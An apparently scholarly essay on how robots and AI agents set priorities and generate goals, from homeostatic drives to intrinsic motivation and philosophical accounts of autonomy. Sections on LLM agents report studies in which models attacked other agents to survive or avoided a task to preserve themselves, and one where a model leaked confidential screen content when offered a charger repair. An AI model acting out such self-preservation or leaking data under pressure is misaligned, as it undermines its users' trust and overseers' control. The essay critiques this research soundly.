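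A simulated pleasure hormone raised the value of a when the robot's situation improved, for example when it began to eat. Suppose the robot is beside food, with a food deficit of 30 and a food cue of 1. Its water deficit is 40 and no water is in sight, so its motivation to drink is 40. If a is 0.2, its motivation to eat is 36 and it leaves to look for water. If a is 0.5, its motivation to eat is 45 and it keeps eating. Pleasure helps the robot finish a meal, as the rising cue did for the can collector at its dock. The formula also avoids the product rule's difficulty with an unseen charger, because the deficit counts in full even when the cue is zero.

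Lewis and Cañamero conclude that pleasure improved the robot's viability and flexibility, even when the pleasure was unrelated to its needs. This benefit is surprising in a robot that can starve, but it depends on how much hormone the designer allows. If the amount were large enough, a robot with food in front of it would eat until it died of thirst.

### Priorities that nobody wrote down

All these agents have a formula for what counts as better or worse. A large language model is first trained to predict text and has no such formula for battery charge or work. It can still control a robot if software describes the situation in words and carries out the action in the model's reply. The priority of the task relative to the battery then depends on the instructions and on whatever the model learned in training.

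Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, had eight models control simulated agents on a grid. Moving used 2 units of energy and standing still used 1. An agent that ran out of energy died. The researchers explained these rules in the instructions but did not tell the agents to stay alive.

In one experiment, researchers told the agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In the dangerous version, it had to cross a poison zone, and the researchers warned it that an agent that stepped on poison would die soon. In another experiment, two agents with 20 units of energy each stood side by side in a world without food, and either could kill the other to take its energy. The researchers repeated this experiment after adding one sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game."

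| Model | Followed the treasure order, safe path | Followed it, poison | Attacked, standard instructions | Attacked, "game" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33.3% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
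| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% | 50% | 0% |

The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, and the published spreads also fit six trials per condition. If so, a fall from 100 to 33.3 per cent would be a fall from six trials to two. That is a large change for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but so few trials give little evidence for ranking the models. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in five trials out of six.

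The treasure test doesn't cleanly separate the task from survival. An agent that expects to die in the poison may also expect to die before it reaches the treasure, in which case staying out doesn't hurt its chances of completing the task. The three models with perfect compliance advanced only 6.7 squares on average when there was poison, against 12.7 to 14 on the safe path, so compliance seems to mean walking into the poison rather than getting the treasure. A fairer test would let the agent deliver the treasure and die afterwards, so that one choice served only the task and the other only survival.

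Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned survival-oriented reasoning from human writing, where it is common. A sceptic can use the same explanation to argue against the term "survival instinct". Many stories describe two starving characters who share a last meal or fight over it, and a model trained on those stories may simply continue the pattern. The instructions already contained many elements of such a story, since they mentioned dying, offered killing as an option and asked the agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings".

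The "game" sentence doesn't settle whether GPT-4o's aggression reflected a genuine instinct or strategic play. Masumori and Ikegami take the fall from 83.3 to 16.7 per cent as a sign of instinct. But the rules and energy levels were the same in both versions, so an agent guarding its energy for its own sake should have behaved the same way in both. The change fits a model that responds to the kind of story it seems to be in. Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording. A more informative test would replace "energy" and "die" with neutral terms, such as a counter and the end of a record, to see whether the agents still protected the counter.

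A robot's owner may care less about where a behaviour comes from than about whether it is reliable. A delivery robot that turns back at a hazard fails to deliver, whether it has an instinct or only imitates one. But a designer who writes a cost function can inspect it and knows that it will stay the same tomorrow, whereas adding one sentence reversed the usual choice in these agents.

### A robot with a failing battery

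In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at Andon Labs put language models in control of a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot built on an iRobot base. The model could drive, take photographs, send messages, check the battery and dock. Each model attempted six tasks related to delivering butter in an office, with five trials per task. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a completion rate of 40 per cent, while people who steered the robot with the same tools averaged 95 per cent.

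During early development, the dock malfunctioned while the robot's battery was running down. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling the robot, and the software kept repeating the instruction to redock. At first the model reported the failed attempts sensibly and recommended that a person check the dock. After about 20 failures, it was producing pages of mock error messages, a parody of a therapy session and a song set to a tune from the musical *Cats*.

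The robot had no competing goals at that point, because docking was its only task. A falling battery cannot explain its worsening output, since the reading was 19 per cent at both the first and the twenty-fifth attempt. The growing record of failures, which the model reread each time, is a more likely cause. The output also borrowed a film line and a show tune, which makes it the best example here of a model repeating human text. Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

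The incident prompted Sharrock and colleagues to run a deliberate test. They made each model believe that its battery was low and its charger broken, and offered to fix the charger if it passed on confidential information from a laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, though the researchers suspect it didn't recognise the content as confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but revealed where the laptop was. The researchers describe no matching trial with a full battery, so the low battery may have made no difference to either result.

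One of the ordinary tasks comes closer to a conflict between work and charging. The robot had to deliver butter, wait until the person had taken it and then return to charge. Grok 4 announced the delivery and docked six seconds later, without waiting for an answer. However, it had started with enough charge and the user had told it to recharge, so this looks more like rushing the task than responding to a low battery. The models' general instructions also gave them a reason to charge, by telling them to put themselves in the best position to help in future when they had nothing left to do.

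### Where the training signal comes from

*Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learned how to get its needs met, but not how to prioritize them. A simulated Reachy, a robot with arms and expressive antennae, had to tell people whether it was hungry, thirsty or curious. It made one of three babbling sounds, and each of the 28 participants tried to hand it the right object. Robot and participant gradually agreed on what the sounds meant. The designers had programmed the robot to always act on its largest deficit and had given every need a set point of 0.5.

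The agents of Cos and colleagues went further by also learning which need to serve first, but they could not have learned that a full stomach was bad. Moerland and colleagues contrast the traditional picture of reinforcement learning, in which a "critic" outside the agent supplies the rewards, with animals, whose critic is part of their own brain. Homeostatic reinforcement learning puts the critic inside the robot, where it computes rewards from the robot's own battery and motors. The robot no longer needs a trainer beside it, but an engineer still wrote the critic. If Berto and colleagues had moved the set point from 30 to 10, the same learning program would have trained the robot to keep its battery nearly flat.

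Language models can acquire priorities that nobody planned. GPT-4o's tendency to value an imaginary agent's energy above a treasure came from outside the model, but nobody at OpenAI needs to have chosen it. A designer can correct a set point, while a habit absorbed from millions of documents has no single line of code to change. In both cases, the machine has no way to correct its own standard. As McFarland expected, something stays fixed in each system, either a number an engineer chose or a training process the machine did not control.

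## Robots that generate their own goals

A robot that learns its priorities still chooses among goals that someone has given it. The can-collecting robot can spend all day weighing charging against collecting without ever forming the goal of getting someone to move the trolley blocking the corridor. To form that goal by itself, it needs something from which to derive it.

### Motivations that give rise to goals

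*Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) sorts everything into four nested classes. An entity is anything with attributes, and an object is an entity that can do something. An agent is an object that serves a goal, whether or not it holds that goal itself. When someone rests a computer on a table, the table becomes an agent because it serves that person's goal of holding the computer up. An autonomous agent also has motivations, from which it generates its own goals. A robot that rivets panels onto a hull for somebody is an agent, and it is autonomous if it also has motivations such as hunger or achievement.

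A motivation such as greed has a strength that may change with the agent's condition, and it may lead to a goal such as robbing a bank. The agent also stores known goals. To generate a goal, it estimates how much each set of stored goals would relieve its motivations, given the goals it is already pursuing, and adopts the best set. It can drop goals by the same kind of calculation. Suppose the can collector cannot clean and charge at once, and estimates that a clear floor would relieve its motivations by 5 points and a full battery by 3. It adopts the goal of a clear floor. If its hunger grows over the next hour, so that a full battery would bring 8 points of relief, it adopts the goal of charging instead.

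An agent can adopt its goals from another agent, but the chain has to start with an agent that generates goals from its own motivations. Luck and d'Inverno, like Covrigaru and Lindsay, hold that an agent can depend on others and still be autonomous. They add that it can even choose to submit to another agent's authority if that serves its motivations.

But the theory barely explains where motivations come from. Luck and d'Inverno treat them as innate and limit each agent to a fixed range. A robot's innate motivations come from its designer, so the chain ends at the robot only because the definition doesn't cover their source.

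The word "generate" also overstates what the procedure does, because the agent retrieves its goals from the store. A greedy agent, for example, can plan to rob a bank only if that goal is already stored. A vacuum cleaner with a variable called "hunger" and a stored goal of being on its dock would meet the formal definition of an autonomous agent. The theory therefore explains well how standing desires select goals, but not how an agent could form a new one.

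### Goals that start with a surprise

Research on goal reasoning studies agents that keep reconsidering their goals as they act, and may change them. In goal-driven autonomy, a common version, the agent forms a new goal after something unexpected happens. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, a 2020 review, describes how such an agent detects that events don't match its plan, looks for a hidden cause and works out what to do about it.

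Suppose the can collector turns its wheels far enough to travel one metre, but moves only 70 centimetres. This differs from what its plan predicted, so it looks for an explanation, which could be worn tyres or a wet floor. The robot backs up a little and finds that its wheels grip normally, which makes worn tyres unlikely. If the floor is wet, someone might slip, so the robot forms the goal of making sure a member of staff knows about the spill. It ranks this goal above collecting cans and recharging, because sending a message takes a second and a fall could injure someone.

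The robot may then have trouble achieving the new goal. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules*, a 2024 paper, describes a cycle in which an agent makes one or more plans for a goal and checks whether events have disrupted them. If a plan fails, the agent tries another. If no plan can work now, it may defer the goal, and in the worst case it drops the goal and forms a new one. The can collector might drive to the reception desk because its radio link is down, wait until morning because nobody is there, and abandon the goal when it sees that someone has mopped the floor.

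NASA tested the detection and explanation steps on a real machine in May 1999, when a program called Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space 1 probe. Engineers simulated three faults. Remote Agent reactivated a failed electronics unit, ignored a sensor that was giving false readings, and switched to a control mode that did not need a stuck thruster. An earlier run had stopped early because a timing error left parts of the software waiting for each other. The test showed that a program could diagnose faults and recover from them in space, but people had set the mission's goals, and the program mainly found other ways to reach them.

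ARTUE, short for Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events, goes further: after explaining a surprise, it reasons about which goals to pursue. Its developers built it in 2010 for a naval strategy simulation in which the agent sees only part of what is happening, so an explanation may involve something it can't see. The design does not depend on any particular setting, but the agent still needs to know how its surroundings work and which conditions call for action. A can-collecting robot with no information about people slipping could correctly diagnose the wet floor and just drive around it.

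The 2024 paper describes a way to add such knowledge gradually. When the agent picks a goal that its human trainer considers wrong, the trainer can suggest another. The system then updates its selection rules so that it follows the trainer's choice in similar situations. This means the designer doesn't have to anticipate every case, although the new judgement comes from the trainer. The researchers tested the method in a search and rescue simulator.

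*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) examines whether forming, refining and revising goals each need a separate mechanism. It uses hierarchical planning for all three, with stored methods that break a large task into smaller ones. This makes the software more coherent, but the methods still limit which goals it can express. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes goal formulation across the wider field as largely domain-specific, and finds that current systems lack the intrinsic drives needed for open-ended exploration.

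### Goals that the robot practises for their own sake

A robot that forms goals only when something surprises it will form few in a quiet building. An autotelic agent instead invents goals and practises reaching them. Its reward comes from intrinsic motivation, which *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) divides into three classes. A robot may seek observations unlike those in its memory, events that its model of the world predicted badly, or improvement in its ability to reach a goal.

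The robot needs a space of possible goals, such as every position where it could leave a can, or every sentence of the form "put this object there". It also needs a measure of its competence at each goal, usually its chance of success within a set number of steps. It then practises the goals where its competence is changing fastest.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define learning progress as the improvement that practice will bring. Since nobody can measure future improvement directly, most systems use recent change as a substitute:

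learning progress = | competence now − competence some time ago |

The vertical bars mean that a fall counts as much as a rise. Suppose the can collector has three goals. It has mastered docking, is getting better at picking up crushed cans, and cannot open a locked door without a key. The third column below shows how it divides its practice if it chooses each goal in proportion to its learning progress. The last column uses Gaven and colleagues' final setting, in which the agent picks a goal at random a fifth of the time.

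| Goal | Competence, earlier and now | Share of practice by progress alone | Share with one fifth random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dock at the charger | 0.96, 0.95 | 5% | 11% |
| Pick up a crushed can | 0.30, 0.49 | 95% | 83% |
| Open a locked door | 0, 0 | 0% | 7% |

The random choices let the robot discover that a goal has become possible, for instance because someone has unlocked the door. Using the absolute value of learning progress makes the robot return to skills that are getting worse. If its success rate at docking fell from 0.95 to 0.75, docking would have a learning progress of 0.20 and take up about half of the practice allocated by progress. Under a rule that counted only improvement, the robot would not choose docking for this practice while its success rate was falling.

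Learning progress should also keep a robot from chasing things it cannot control. A robot that seeks surprise could spend hours guessing which of two lifts will arrive next, because it would never learn to predict the answer. Its success rate would stay near one half, so its true learning progress would be zero. However, the robot has to estimate that rate from a limited number of guesses. If it compares its last 20 guesses with the 20 before, chance alone makes the two rates differ by about 0.13 on average, not far below the 0.19 for crushed cans. Reducing that average difference to 0.02 would take about 800 guesses in each group. At one guess a minute, the robot would spend almost 27 hours on a single useless goal.

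### A robot with joysticks and an agent with sentences

In an experiment by Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, a humanoid robot torso with an arm could reach two joysticks. The joysticks controlled a second, smaller robot that could push a ball. Moving the ball changed a light and a sound. The torso started with no information about any of this. It set itself goals for each object, such as moving its hand, a joystick or the ball along a particular path, and reused what it learned about one object when it practised with another.

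The experimenters gave the torso no target skill, but it learned to use the joysticks as tools for moving things it couldn't reach. They found that it learned the complex skills more efficiently by practising a wide range of goals than by aiming at those skills directly. A robot that practises only changing the light gets no useful feedback until it happens to move the ball, while one that also practises moving the joysticks learns something much earlier. Gaven and colleagues cite this work as evidence that physical robots can learn tool use in a few dozen hours. However, the experimenters chose which objects the robot would track, so it invented goals within spaces they had defined.

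MAGELLAN extends learning progress to goals written as sentences. Its agent is a language model that acts in Little-Zoo, a text-only simulated world. The goals vary in difficulty and belong to hidden families that depend on common sense, so practice on one goal can help with others like it. These gains are hard to detect without repeatedly testing the agent on every goal.

To do so, a copy of the language model reads a goal, and a small network attached to it predicts the agent's chance of success. The system trains both on the results of recent attempts. Because similar sentences produce similar internal patterns, each result also changes the predictions for related goals, including goals the agent has never tried. The system keeps older versions of the predictor and measures learning progress on any goal as the difference between an old prediction and the current one. When Gaven and colleagues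 trained only the small network and left the language model unchanged, the results were poor.

They compared MAGELLAN with four methods that represent earlier approaches.

| Method | How it estimates competence | Detects when practice on one goal helps with others | Needs groups made by experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular tests | Stops training to test every goal | Yes | No |
| Regular tests by group | Stops training to test a sample from each group | Partly | Yes |
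| Practice record | Uses past attempts at the same goal | No | No |
| Practice record by group | Pools past attempts within each group | Partly | Yes |
| MAGELLAN | Predicts success from the wording of the goal | Yes | No |

Only MAGELLAN enabled the agent to fully master a large set of goals that changed during training. It did about as well as a method that relied on goals grouped by experts, so much of its advantage is that it doesn't need an expert to sort the goals in advance. This would help a household robot considerably, since nobody can sort every possible household request beforehand.

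The agent was less independent than the word "autotelic" suggests. It decided which goals to practise and when, which is motivational autonomy, but it didn't invent the goals, because the experimenters supplied both the initial ones and those added later. Little-Zoo also has no motor wear or battery drain, so we can't infer from the result how well a physical robot could sustain the practice.

### Keeping options open

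A robot can also look for goals among the situations that would give it the most control. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of control called empowerment, the greatest amount of information that a robot's actions can carry to its own later sensor readings. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the robot can bring about in a given number of steps. A can-collecting robot has an empowerment of 2 bits in a dead end with four possible outcomes, and 4 bits at a junction with 16. With a flat battery it has only one possible outcome, so its empowerment is zero. A robot that sought empowerment might therefore make it a goal to recharge, or to get a door unlocked, without a separate need for either. But it might also stay at the junction indefinitely, because empowerment depends on how many outcomes are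 possible and not on whether they are useful.

### Tying a robot's goals to its user's purposes

The joystick robot's curiosity could do little harm on a table, but Baldassarre and colleagues warn that in a home, a robot that follows its intrinsic motivations might search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. It might also spend its time on skills that nobody needs. They measure how useful free exploration is by letting a robot explore and then giving it tasks drawn at random from those a user might set in the same place. Most of what the robot teaches itself in a small laboratory will be useful for these tasks, but in a house there is far more to learn than it has time for.

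Their purpose framework connects what a robot explores to what people want from it. A purpose is an objective that a designer or user has for the robot, such as having different fruits in different containers. Inside the robot, an objective may be a need or a mission. The designer builds in needs, such as keeping the battery charged. The robot acquires missions during its working life. A mission may come from instructions or demonstrations, or the robot may create it to support a need or mission it already has.

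Needs and missions do not refer to a particular place, so the robot has to turn them into goals wherever it is. To find goals for the fruit mission, it identifies the fruits and containers in the room and works out which arrangements would satisfy the mission, so the designer doesn't need to know anything about the room. In one kitchen, the goal might be to put bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another, to put apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

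Baldassarre and colleagues call a robot aligned with its user when the robot's goal and the user's goal correspond to the same states of the world. Two goals can be worded identically and still correspond to different states. If the robot's camera can't distinguish wax fruit from real fruit, the robot may satisfy its own version of the mission by filling the fruit bowl with wax apples.

How much the robot should learn also depends on the user's purpose. If the user only wants the table cleared, the robot needs to reach just one suitable arrangement reliably, but if the user plans to request a different arrangement each day, it needs to master as many as possible. Open-ended practice is much more useful in the second case because the robot cannot predict which arrangement the user will request next.

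### The robot that visited too often

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the framework with a hypothetical robot that has a need to recharge and a mission to be near a smiling person during the day. The robot scores a situation by multiplying its value for each objective by that objective's priority and adding the results:

total value = (priority of visiting × value for visiting) + (priority of charging × value for charging)

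At first, visiting has a priority of 10 by day and charging a priority of 2, so the robot visits the person and neglects its battery. At night, the mission has no influence and the robot recharges, but on one trip it happens to pass close to the person, who is asleep. The user then lowers the priority of visiting to 5 and gives visits at night a negative value. With these changes, the robot visits by day, recharges when necessary and stays away from the person at night.

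Whether the revision works depends on both the values and the priorities. Suppose a daytime visit has a value of 1, and the value of charging rises from 0.5 to 4 as the battery empties.

| Battery | Score for charging | Score for visiting, first settings | Score for visiting, revised settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly full | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Half full | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| Low | 8 | 10 | 5 |

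Under the first settings, the robot visits even when its battery is low. Under the revised settings, it goes to charge once the value of charging rises above 2.5. But if that value never rose above 2, the revised robot would also keep visiting until its battery ran out. Someone still has to choose these numbers, so the framework still faces the problem of setting an exchange rate between unlike needs.

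The penalty for visits at night can also be too small. Suppose such a visit has a value of −1, which becomes −5 with the priority of 5, and the only charger is beside the bed. The trip scores 4 − 5 = −1 when the battery is half full, so the robot stays away, but it scores 8 − 5 = 3 when the battery is low, so the robot disturbs the sleeper. Baldassarre and colleagues mention an alternative, a strict hierarchy in which a high-priority objective such as safety comes before any other. That would protect the sleeper but sometimes leave the robot without power.

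The robot in this scenario has motivational autonomy because it chooses when to visit and when to recharge, but the user noticed and corrected its bad behaviour. The scenario shows how a user could adjust such a robot, but it is a thought experiment with eight imagined trials and provides no evidence about how many corrections a real household would need.

### Autonomy against alignment

People want a robot to explore freely because it may learn useful things they did not think to ask for, but the same freedom lets it pursue goals they would reject. Baldassarre and colleagues call this conflict the autonomy-alignment problem. Close supervision can keep a robot from learning useful skills. A robot that practises only visiting people may never learn to open doors, which it will need to do the first time someone shuts one. The framework lets the robot create a mission to open doors because doing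 so supports visiting. But the same reasoning could lead it to practise opening the door of the forbidden room, unless another need or mission rules that out.

Luck and d'Inverno argue that if autonomy means generating one's own goals, then by definition nobody can control an autonomous agent from outside. A designer can only build in motivations that constrain it from within. They warn that such autonomy could be very dangerous in systems that control tanks or missiles, and suggest that future work might look for other means of influence, including some equivalent of drugs or hypnosis. Their argument rules out complete external control, but the visiting robot shows that partial control is possible. Its user changed what it valued but let it find its own goals in each new place.

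The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* suggests that the conflict may grow as robots become more capable. It argues that a large part of intelligence is the ability to set new goals and to recognise when a changed world calls for different values, so more intelligence may inevitably bring more autonomy. This conclusion follows too easily if intelligence includes setting goals by definition. A can-collecting robot could also become more intelligent by finding better routes and recognising more kinds of litter, while keeping the same aims. The argument is stronger for robots that must work in places their designers never saw, because detailed instructions are least useful there.

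### Is the rule that makes the goals a fixed goal?

A sceptic can object that none of these machines gets beyond the goals people gave it. The visiting robot creates missions only to support needs and missions it already has. MAGELLAN's agent picks whichever goal it is learning fastest, but the researchers wrote the system's overall objective, which is to raise its average success over all its goals. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) describes a general principle, from the work of Castelfranchi and others, that an agent adopts a goal only if it believes the goal will serve goals it already has. If that is right, every new goal is instrumental, and the chain of goals always leads back to something the agent did not generate.

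The 2015 paper itself explores a way around the principle. Its agents start with rules and no goals. They discover goals that would explain what they already do, then adjust their future behaviour to fit those goals. Such an agent doesn't adopt its first goal to serve an earlier one. A sceptic can reply that somebody built the mechanism for discovering and adopting goals, and that the agent did not choose it.

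The fixed instruction "Practise what you are learning fastest" is more like a motivation, such as greed, than a goal, such as robbing a bank, because it does not describe a state that a robot could reach. A fixed motivation can lead to very different goals in different places. Suppose the can-collecting robot can form goals by placing any of 50 kinds of object in any of 20 relations to another kind. That gives 49,000 goals, and no designer would consider them one by one. If the robot then practises balancing a can on a door handle, its designer foresaw the form of the goal but not the goal itself. Baldassarre and colleagues would also let robots create new ways of representing their missions, perhaps with the help of a language model. The designer might then not foresee even the form.

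The objection is right about where the goals come from, but they can still be new. The robot keeps or drops them by a fixed standard. Once the can collector stops improving at its balancing trick, however good it has become, the learning-progress rule switches it to practising something else, and the robot has no way to decide that balancing cans is worth doing anyway.

A generated goal can outlast the reason for it. The philosopher Aaron Sloman, whose work on motives Luck and d'Inverno discuss, observed that an agent sometimes comes to value a subgoal as an end because it has lost the information about why it adopted the subgoal. A can-collecting robot might learn to hold doors open to reach the cans behind them. If it kept the goal but lost the record of the reason, it would go on holding doors open on a floor without any cans.

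## What would make a goal the robot's own

An office manager tells the can-collecting robot to clean the fourth floor. The robot has a fifth of its charge left and the charger is far away. By the product rule, charging scores 0.16 and the job 0.15, so the software rejects the job. The robot sends the manager a short message and drives to the charger.

This robot has motivational autonomy, but the manager may still feel that the refusal was the manufacturer's, since the manufacturer supplied both the goal of staying charged and the formula. In *Autonomy and Artificiality* (1993), the British philosopher Margaret Boden describes two opposed intuitions. In the classical AI view, an agent loses autonomy when its surroundings determine what it does. Researchers who build robots that respond directly to their surroundings tend to think that an agent is a puppet if it follows a preset inner plan.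 No order determined the can collector's behaviour, but the robot did follow the manufacturer's formula.

A goal can be someone's own even if they didn't choose it. People don't choose to get hungry, for example, but their wish to eat is still theirs. A robot might therefore have goals of its own without choosing them. Philosophers and roboticists have tried to explain what makes a goal a system's own in terms of the system's body, the way it produces itself, its attitude to its own desires, and its history.

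### A body to keep stable

The philosopher Pim Haselager thought that roboticists and philosophers meant different things by "autonomy". Roboticists usually mean working without an operator, while philosophers mean choosing one's own goals, which robots cannot do if programmers supply them all. In *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy*, Haselager (2005) proposed that both groups could work on the question of what makes a goal one's own. He suggested that the body and its ongoing attempt to keep itself stable make a goal one's own.

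A 2007 post on the blog Institutional Robotics argues that a system can have goals of its own without being free to choose them, provided they matter to its success or failure. On this view, a robot's goals are its own when they arise from its body and controller working together to keep internal variables within bounds, which biologists call homeostasis. A robot that regulates its energy level therefore has a goal that is in some way its own, even though it cannot ignore it.

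By this standard, the can collector's refusal serves one of the robot's own goals, but cleaning the fourth floor would not have, because nothing in the robot's body gets worse if the cans stay where they are. This matches how people ordinarily think of the charge as being for the robot, and of cleaning as work it does for the office.

But very simple devices meet the standard too. A phone that dims its screen at 20 per cent also acts to preserve its charge, and few people would say the phone has a goal of its own. Running flat doesn't even damage the can collector. Once someone plugs it in, it carries on with the same parts and software, so it is not obvious what the robot stood to lose.

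Haselager proposes reducing the designer's role by letting artificial evolution shape the robot's controller, and ideally its body too. He also suggests adding autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing produces its own parts. But an evolved robot still reflects the experimenter's fitness function, and by appealing to autopoiesis, Haselager concedes that regulating a battery is a rather weak basis for calling a goal the robot's own.

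A hunger striker poses the opposite problem, because her refusal to eat works against her body's stability yet seems more her own than her hunger does. Haselager could allow for this by treating bodily stability as only one way to own a goal. He would then need another explanation of what makes the hunger striker's goal her own, and of how a robot could own any goal beyond its own upkeep.

Muntean and Wright (2007), in *Autonomous agency, AI, and allostasis*, also start from bodily regulation. They argue that mechanism and autonomy seem incompatible only when people confuse autonomy with agency. Separating the two makes it clearer how autonomy could emerge from complex forms of control, especially homeostatic ones. For artificial systems, they recommend allostasis, a more capable form of regulation in which a system prepares for needs before they arise, for instance by changing its own set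 points, instead of only correcting existing deficits.

An allostatic can collector might learn that Friday parties leave a lot of cans. On Friday at noon it would raise its target charge, and with its battery at 60 per cent it might turn down a job that it would have accepted on a Tuesday. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) tested this kind of regulation in a small simulated society of artificial animals, whose internal signals imitated hormones such as cortisol and oxytocin. In several changing environments, the agents that used these signals to adjust themselves were better at staying viable than purely reactive ones.

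A robot can stay viable without owning its goals, though. Anticipation helps answer the complaint that the designer picked the set point, since the robot picked Friday's set point itself. But it followed a rule for changing set points, and the designer picked that rule. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated animals also learned to act before a deficit appeared, and their set points never moved. Anticipation makes a robot better at looking after itself, but it is hard to see why it should make the goal more the robot's own.

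The emphasis on the body may be misplaced. According to *Glamour muscles* (2023), having a body is different from being embodied, and a program that cannot move through physical space could, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks. If that is right, the can collector's wheels and casing matter less than how the system depends on whatever keeps it going.

### A system that produces itself

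Smithers (1997), in *Autonomy in Robots and Other Agents*, complained that AI researchers used "autonomous" so loosely that they had lost an important concept. He argued that in biology, philosophy, ethics and law, autonomy means making one's own laws and is closely tied to having an identity of one's own. A thermostat or a can-collecting robot only regulates itself, keeping a variable in range according to a law it had no part in making.

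Smithers also had a practical reason for wanting robots that make their own laws. The places where people live and work have a stable overall layout but so much local change that a robot keeps encountering new situations. This is a good reason to want robots that learn, but it doesn't show that they must make their own laws, because a robot with a fixed reward can also learn to deal with new situations.

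In *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) try to demystify the idea that a physical system can make its own laws. They define an autonomous system as several processes that actively generate and sustain an identity under precarious conditions. Each process depends on at least one other process in the system, although it may also need outside help. "Precarious" means that the processes would run down without support from the rest of the network. A living cell is the standard example. Its chemical reactions produce the membrane, the membrane keeps the reacting chemicals together, and neither lasts long without the other.

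The can collector is built differently. Its motors do not make its wheels, and if the controller breaks, the other parts can sit on a shelf for years. Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that such a system can only follow its design, however adaptive it seems. It may learn, but at some level it reaches a limit that the designer imposed, so its goals are the designer's.

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, explain why giving a robot a module for its needs would not make its goals its own. They discuss a robot, described by Domenico Parisi, whose behavior is affected by two inputs for hunger and thirst. In their view, it is a metaphor at best to say that this robot drinks because it wants to avoid being thirsty. The module only complicates the path from the sensors to the motors, and the input represents thirst only to the people watching.

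Froese and Ziemke think the robot lacks concern for its own existence. They take this idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared organisms with machines such as target-seeking torpedoes. A machine exists whether or not it is running, but an organism has to keep going to exist, so it has something to be concerned about. On this view, the can collector's refusal was not an act of self-preservation, because the robot would have gone on existing on the fourth floor with a flat battery. Froese and Ziemke acknowledge that their conclusion about meaning does not strictly follow from this difference, and they ask readers to judge it by how well it fits into a coherent theory.

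Whether any robot could meet the requirement depends on what counts as keeping oneself in existence. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1998) distinguishes three senses of metabolism. The paper is about life, not the ownership of goals, but the distinction is useful here because Jonas considered metabolism the source of all intrinsic value.

In the weakest sense, metabolism is dependence on energy. Even creatures that exist only inside a computer qualify, since they disappear when it loses power. In a stronger sense, each individual has its own limited supply of energy and uses it to act. Grey Walter's tortoises and the can collector have this kind of metabolism. In the sense that biologists use, a creature also uses energy to build and maintain its body. The EcoBots do not qualify, because the bacteria inside them maintain themselves but the robots do not. Boden (1999) concludes that this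 sense rules out living robots unless they are biochemical. This sense would allow artificial life made from suitable chemicals, but such life would probably not look much like a robot.

*Autonomy: a review and a reappraisal* (Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo, 2007) therefore separates behavioural autonomy, which comes in degrees, from constitutive autonomy, a system's ability to produce its own identity. Strictly speaking, constitutive autonomy is all-or-nothing, though some researchers have proposed graded versions. Better software could make the can collector increasingly independent in what it does without bringing it any closer to producing its own identity.

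Di Paolo and Iizuka nevertheless think that artificial autonomy is possible. They worded their definition so that metabolism would be only one way to satisfy it. They propose that the designer set up conditions in which an autonomous system could form, rather than specify the system directly. Froese and Di Paolo (2008) tried to put this into practice in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?* Experimenters who evolve robots normally decide in advance what counts as an individual, although the system is supposed to settle that for itself. Froese and Di Paolo therefore proposed to evolve only a background medium in which an individual might form, but they concluded that their model did not meet all the criteria.

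Froese and Di Paolo also reply to a group of researchers in San Sebastián who think the whole approach is bound to fail. The group argues that robots are made of inert parts, so their designers always have to supply more organisation than the robots can produce. Living things, by contrast, start from chemicals that are already active. Froese and Di Paolo accept this argument for metabolism but think it may not apply to the brain, whose activity might sustain a separate identity.

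Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, discuss a related proposal to base a robot's values on patterns of sensing and moving that keep themselves going, such as habits. If the can collector checked the east corridor first every morning, and each check strengthened the tendency to do so again, the habit would sustain itself without a designer's instruction.

In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge suggest that a robot's value function could be empowerment, which measures how much control the robot's actions give it over what it senses. Empowerment depends on the robot's body and not on anyone's task, so it is a better candidate for the robot's own goal than a reward for collecting cans. But a designer still has to program the robot to maximise empowerment.

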